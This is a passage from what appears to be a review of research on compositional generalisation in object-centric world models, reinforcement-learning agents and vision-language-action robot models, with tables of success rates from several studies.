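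With new object colours, the slot model kept the highest success rate on the block task, while DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. On the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original results under every change. Both models use features from a large pretrained image network, and Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that these features probably explain most of the robustness. All the models failed when an object changed shape, since a new shape also responds differently to a push. The tests did not cover new pairings of properties or extra objects to manipulate, which the researchers leave to future work.

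They also found that planning success on the block task rose with how cleanly the slots separated the objects (a correlation of 0.96) and levelled off once the separation was good. Their best simple version succeeded in 85% of attempts. An earlier method reached the same rate with slots that mixed objects with the background, because it also received the agent's own position and trained by predicting hidden slots. Clean slots are therefore useful but not necessary for this task.

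The newest model of this type, *GOLeWM* (2026), trains its slots and predictions together and had the highest average success on four benchmarks. It predicts both the slots and a code for the whole scene, and its success on the block task fell sharply without the whole-scene prediction.

### Tests on new objects, skills and counts

The broadest test of generalisation comes from Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. Their model divides each object's vector into a constant part $c^i$, such as colour and shape, and a changing part $d^i$, such as position and speed. It also predicts which objects interact at each moment:

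$$d^i_{t+1}=f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t,c^i,a_t)+\sum_{j\in N_t(i)}f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t,d^j_t,c^j)$$

The full version adds random noise. $N_t(i)$ contains only the objects that affect object $i$ at time $t$, so the edges of the graph change as objects meet and separate. One part of the policy chooses the next interaction, such as one between the arm and the kettle, and another carries it out.

The table compares this agent with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and the entity transformer of Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, which has no world model. All numbers are success rates on changed tasks.

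| Changed task | Extra training | Feng and colleagues | Entity transformer | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch objects of new colours | None | 91% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Push three cubes after training on two | None | 86% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Push two cubes and flip three switches after training on two of each separately | None | 81% | 73% | 66% | 65% |
| New sequence of familiar kitchen chores | 200,000 steps | 73% | 65% | 59% | 62% |
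| Household object with a new colour and size | 1 million steps | 79% | 70% | 62% | 65% |
| Seven household objects, some new, after training on five | 1 million steps | 70% | 65% | 58% | 63% |

The first three tests are zero-shot, although the agent received separate rewards for the two subtasks in the third. The other tests allow further training, so they measure how fast an agent adapts. The new model led in every row except the first, where TD-MPC2 did best. Its lead over the entity transformer was at most nine points, often within the variation between runs.

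A separate test raised the number of objects from three to eight while the world model stayed fixed.

| Objects | Feng and colleagues | Entity transformer | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (training) | 93% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| 6 | 81% | 77% | 54% | 62% |
| 8 | 70% | 62% | 44% | 53% |

This is one of the few comparisons that test agents on more objects than they trained with in which the holistic agents had mastered the training task. Both holistic agents' success rates fell much more than those of the two agents that divide the scene into objects. If the chance of success with each object stayed constant, the new model's 93% would fall to 86% with six objects and 82% with eight, so part of its decline comes from having more objects to handle. The same calculation for DreamerV3 gives 92% with six objects, but it achieved only 54%.

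Most of the advantage seems to come from dividing the scene into objects, because the entity transformer did nearly as well without predicting anything. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, since Feng and colleagues do not say whether the policies trained further on the larger scenes. The entity transformer solved 77% of six-cube tasks in their study but only 40% in its original study, which suggests that their task was easier or that the policy had extra training.

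Feng and colleagues then removed parts of their method on household tasks with five objects in training and seven in the test.

| Version | Training task | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81% | 70% |
| Every object connected to every other | 63% | 52% |
| No separate choice of interactions | 58% | 42% |
| World model trained on random actions | 64% | 48% |

Connecting all the objects lowered performance by 18 points on both the training task and the task with new objects, so the selective edges helped the agent learn but did not reduce its drop in performance on new objects. Removing the policy's choice of interactions lowered performance more on the new objects than on the training task.

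The training data mattered about as much as the model's structure. For all the robot tasks, the world model learned from 2,000 episodes recorded by trained DreamerV3 agents. This gave the method an advantage in the paper's comparisons of learning speed, because the baselines learned from scratch. Success on the new objects fell by 22 points when the recordings were replaced with random actions, a larger drop than when every object was connected to every other.

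## Varied training as another route to generalisation

Feng and colleagues' results depended on the training data as well as the model's structure. Some researchers go further and argue that an ordinary network will recombine what it has learned if its training is varied enough, even if no part of it divides the scene into objects.

### An agent without object structure

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested this claim with an agent that has no object vectors, graph or attention. Three convolutional layers process the camera image, one recurrent network reads the instruction, and another serves as memory. The agent moves through a simulated 3D room of everyday objects and sees it in first person.

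In the lifting experiment, the room held two objects, and an instruction such as "find a helicopter" or "lift a pencil" named one of them. Choosing the wrong object ended the episode without reward. The agent trained on finding every object in a set but on lifting only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder experiment, it trained on lifting all the objects but on putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place in over 90% of attempts.

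This is easier in the simulator than it would be for a real robot, because lifting works in much the same way whatever the object's shape. An agent that can find a helicopter and lift a pencil therefore already has the movements for lifting a helicopter, but it must still combine the verb and the noun in a new way.

Negation was harder. The agent learned instructions such as finding the object that was *not* a box, and the test used nouns it had never seen negated. With two objects in the room, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

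| Nouns negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on other nouns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When trained on six nouns, the agent did worse than chance in tests, often going to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects. With 100 nouns, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 60 points to 13.

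*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports the same trend. The study trained a robot on a third of all possible verb-adjective-noun commands and tested it on the rest. The success rate on untrained commands was 85.1% with a vocabulary of 17 words and 29% with 11. The smaller vocabulary also meant 16 training commands instead of 60, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

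*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests the amount and variety of training data separately, in networks that classify images. Adding more images of the same kind was not enough, and accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. With the number of images held fixed, networks generalised better when the images covered more classes. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* found that less varied training images raised accuracy on familiar combinations but lowered it on new ones.

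### The agent's point of view

Hill and colleagues also compared environments by building the placing task in both the 3D room and a flat grid world, with ten objects in total. The agent practised placing three of them and only lifting the other seven, and was then tested on placing those seven. Each row of the table averages five agents.

| Environment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the other seven objects |
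|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed view of the whole grid | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid world, smaller view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Centring the view on the agent closed most of the gap between the grid and the room. Hill and colleagues treat the centred view as a property of the environment, but it is also a choice of representation. Centring an image on the agent is roughly like listing positions relative to the player, which raised the score of Derstroff and colleagues' MLP almost fourfold. Part of the evidence that rich environments help generalisation is therefore evidence that a kind of structure helps, though it doesn't show that object vectors do.

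Being able to move also helped the agent generalise. Hill and colleagues trained the same network in two ways to pick out objects by colour and shape. It chose correctly in 80% of cases with new pairings when trained as a classifier that saw one still image per instruction, and in every case when trained as an agent that could walk up to the objects. They compare the changing view to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training examples.

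These experiments show that a generic network can recombine verbs, nouns, colours and shapes. Hill and colleagues trained no structured agent for comparison, so the results do not show that object structure is unnecessary. No test scene contained more objects than the agent had trained with.

### Changing the network and the data together

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) compared generic networks with modular ones, which assemble small networks into a layout that suits each question. Both had to answer questions about pairs of objects in synthetic pictures after training on only a small subset of the possible pairs. The modular networks generalised much more systematically, but only with the right layout. When they had to learn the layout themselves, they often learned an unhelpful one.

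Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, changed both the network architecture and the variety of the training data. Their networks learned from correct examples, without rewards, to turn commands such as "push a circle cautiously" into moves on a grid. In one test, a network that had learned to push and walk "while spinning" had to pull while spinning. The original data contained four adverbs, and Ruis and Lake generated up to 150 more by inventing new ways of moving.

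The generic network failed on the new verb-adverb pair even with all the extra adverbs. Ruis and Lake had enlarged it to use the additional data, so a lack of capacity is not an obvious explanation. Their modular network has separate parts for locating the target, planning a route, deciding how to push or pull, and adapting the moves to the adverb. It did benefit from the extra adverbs, and improved on the best earlier results by 70% and 40% on two tests. But the added adverbs had to resemble the ones in the test.

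The modular network also had the advantage of training each part on correct intermediate answers, which the generic network never received. Each part handles part of the task rather than part of the scene. The closest parallel with objects is Mambelli and colleagues' experiment with distractor cubes, where the relation networks also gained more from varied training than the attention agent did.

Larger generic networks do not reliably close the gap. *COGITAO* reports no noticeable improvement on new compositions as its models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, though it cites another study that suggests the opposite. But in StarCraft II, the relational agent's advantage with extra units shrank as the networks grew.

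### Large robot models and new instructions

If varied training helps models generalise, it seems most likely to do so in vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a network trained on large collections of images and text. Researchers then train it on robot demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They usually adapt it to a particular robot, or fine-tune it, on a much narrower set of demonstrations. Three studies from 2026 tested VLAs on instructions that combine familiar elements in ways those demonstrations do not contain.

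*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) used four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. The demonstrations covered the four pairings in which cube and plate match in colour, and the other twelve were used for testing. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one element of a trained household task at a time: the object, its destination or the surrounding scene. It also included objects that the robot had not handled in any demonstration. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) placed five objects in five regions of a table. Each object appeared in three regions during training and in the other two during testing.

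| Study | Models | Success on familiar combinations | Success on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Three | 99–100% | 1–8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five | 86–98% | 9–39% |
| Emukpere and colleagues | One | 44% | 0% |

Varied pretraining evidently did not protect these models from a narrow set of demonstrations. In Yang and colleagues' task, a rule such as "put the cube on the plate of its own colour" fits every demonstration, so a model can fit the data without using the second half of the instruction. On a real robot, the standard model picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

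Hill and colleagues' agent received no reward for approaching the wrong object, so it had to use the instruction to succeed. A VLA trained to imitate demonstrations gets no such correction if it can predict the next movement from the scene alone.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, called CRAFT, adds this pressure without new demonstrations.

1. It keeps a camera image from a demonstration and replaces the instruction with an unseen pairing.
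2. It identifies the skill that the new instruction requires at that moment, such as picking up the yellow cube, and finds a demonstration of it.
3. The network has one internal code for the skill and another for the visible scene. CRAFT combines the skill code from the altered instruction with the scene code from the demonstration it found.
4. Training adjusts the skill code until the network reproduces the movement in that demonstration.

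If the altered instruction changes only a later step, for example by naming a different plate while the robot is still reaching for the cube, the original movement is still correct and is used as the target.

CRAFT raised success on the unseen pairings to between 64% and 84%, and on the real robot from 9 to 43 of 60 attempts. It needed both kinds of altered instruction. For one model, changing only the current step gave 15% success, changing only later steps gave 0.4%, and changing both gave 84%. Tasks with a third step, pressing a button, remained harder, with 32% to 63% success. Yang and colleagues evaluated one trained network per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. CRAFT combines the two approaches by varying the instructions and separating the skill from the scene inside the network.

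Zhang and colleagues found that their models could still make the necessary movements. When the researchers moved the gripper to a suitable position near the correct object and then let the unchanged model take over, the share of successful grasps in eight of the recombined tasks rose from 64.5% to 95.8%. Their full method, ReGuide, receives the objects' positions, guides the gripper whenever the model heads for the wrong object, and returns control to the model for the detailed movements. It raised success rates on the changed tasks to between 69% and 94.5% for three models. With positions estimated from camera images instead of the simulator's exact values, the best model still reached 87.5%.

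This result depended on the model's own movements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a fixed routine that lowered the gripper and closed it, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. As in WAVE, a list of separate objects guides the choice, while a network trained on simpler or more familiar situations does the handling.

Emukpere and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by training on more varied data. They placed the objects anywhere on the table and increased the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations. Success went from 2% to 1% for a small VLA and from 4% to 6% for a larger one. The test drew its scenes in the same way as the training data, so the models had not learned even the training task. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that varied training improves generalisation. Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to choosing the wrong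 object. But the small model succeeded in only 15% of attempts even when the table held a single object, so imprecise grasping must account for many of the failures.

### Adding object tokens

A VLA receives its camera image as a series of vectors called tokens, usually one for each small patch. Two studies replaced most of these with tokens for objects and compared the result with OpenVLA, which uses 256 patch tokens.

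*SlotVLA* (Hanyu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) kept four object slots chosen for their relevance to the instruction. A second version added 16 to 24 tokens for relations, such as that between the gripper and a bowl. The table shows success on four groups of simulated tasks.

| Task group | Patches | Object slots | Object slots and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals in one layout | 77% | 77% | 86% |
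| Different objects | 70% | 90% | 91% |
| Different spatial arrangements | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| Long tasks | 56% | 12% | 31% |

The structured versions did well in simple layouts but fell behind when arrangements varied or tasks were long. Hanyu and colleagues point out that four slots cannot represent scenes with up to 29 objects. The slots also needed to track the same objects from frame to frame. Without training for this, success in the first group fell from 86% to 40%. The models had trained on all of these tasks, so the table shows how well they learned them, not whether they can handle new combinations of objects.

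*Focusing on What Matters* (Bendikas, Dijkman and colleagues, 2025) used seven object tokens and nine patches around the gripper. Its model trained more than twice as fast as OpenVLA. On a real robot, it succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts at familiar tasks and 11 of 24 at new ones, such as putting a rubber duck in a bowl that had held a banana in training. OpenVLA succeeded in 13 of 25 and 7 of 24. Success on new tasks was 26 percentage points lower for the object-token model and 23 points lower for OpenVLA, so the tokens improved performance overall but did not reduce the loss on new tasks. With so few attempts, even the overall advantage is uncertain.

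*More Structure, Not More Capacity* found a clearer benefit in a smaller imitation policy that picks up a cube, which succeeded 55% of the time with slots and 33% with a single vector. None of these three studies tested pairings of familiar objects and destinations that were withheld from training, a test on which VLAs with patch tokens do very badly.

### How structure and data can replace each other

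Structure and varied data both reduce the number of wrong rules that a network can learn. Data rule out a wrong rule when an example contradicts it, while structure can rule it out before training starts. In the task with cubes and plates, a network could use one part to select the cube and another to select the plate, with each part reading only its own words in the instruction. This network could not learn the wrong rule that the colours must match, and the four demonstrations with matching colours would contain all the information it needed about each cube and plate. A generic network would also need demonstrations in which the colours differ.

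The saving grows with the number of elements. With 100 objects and 10 destinations there are 1,000 pairings, but 100 well-chosen ones include every object and every destination. A generic network may need many more than 100, though probably not all 1,000, since Hill and colleagues' agent learned to apply verbs to nouns without practising each pair. Similarly, the recordings that were enough for Zhou and colleagues' entity transformer were far too few for their MLP.

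Varied training is a weaker substitute for graph and object-based representations when the number of objects changes. A new pairing combines elements already in the training data, whereas a fourth cube adds an input that is absent from three-cube scenes. A designer could add larger scenes to the training data, but an agent that learns by trial and error must first succeed in them, and it rarely does without a gradual schedule like that of Li and colleagues.

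Some generic networks generalise better than others. The convolutional Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues, which applies the same weights across the whole grid, coped well with extra boxes. Object structure does not remove the need for varied training, since Haramati and colleagues' entity transformer failed with two cubes after training on one.
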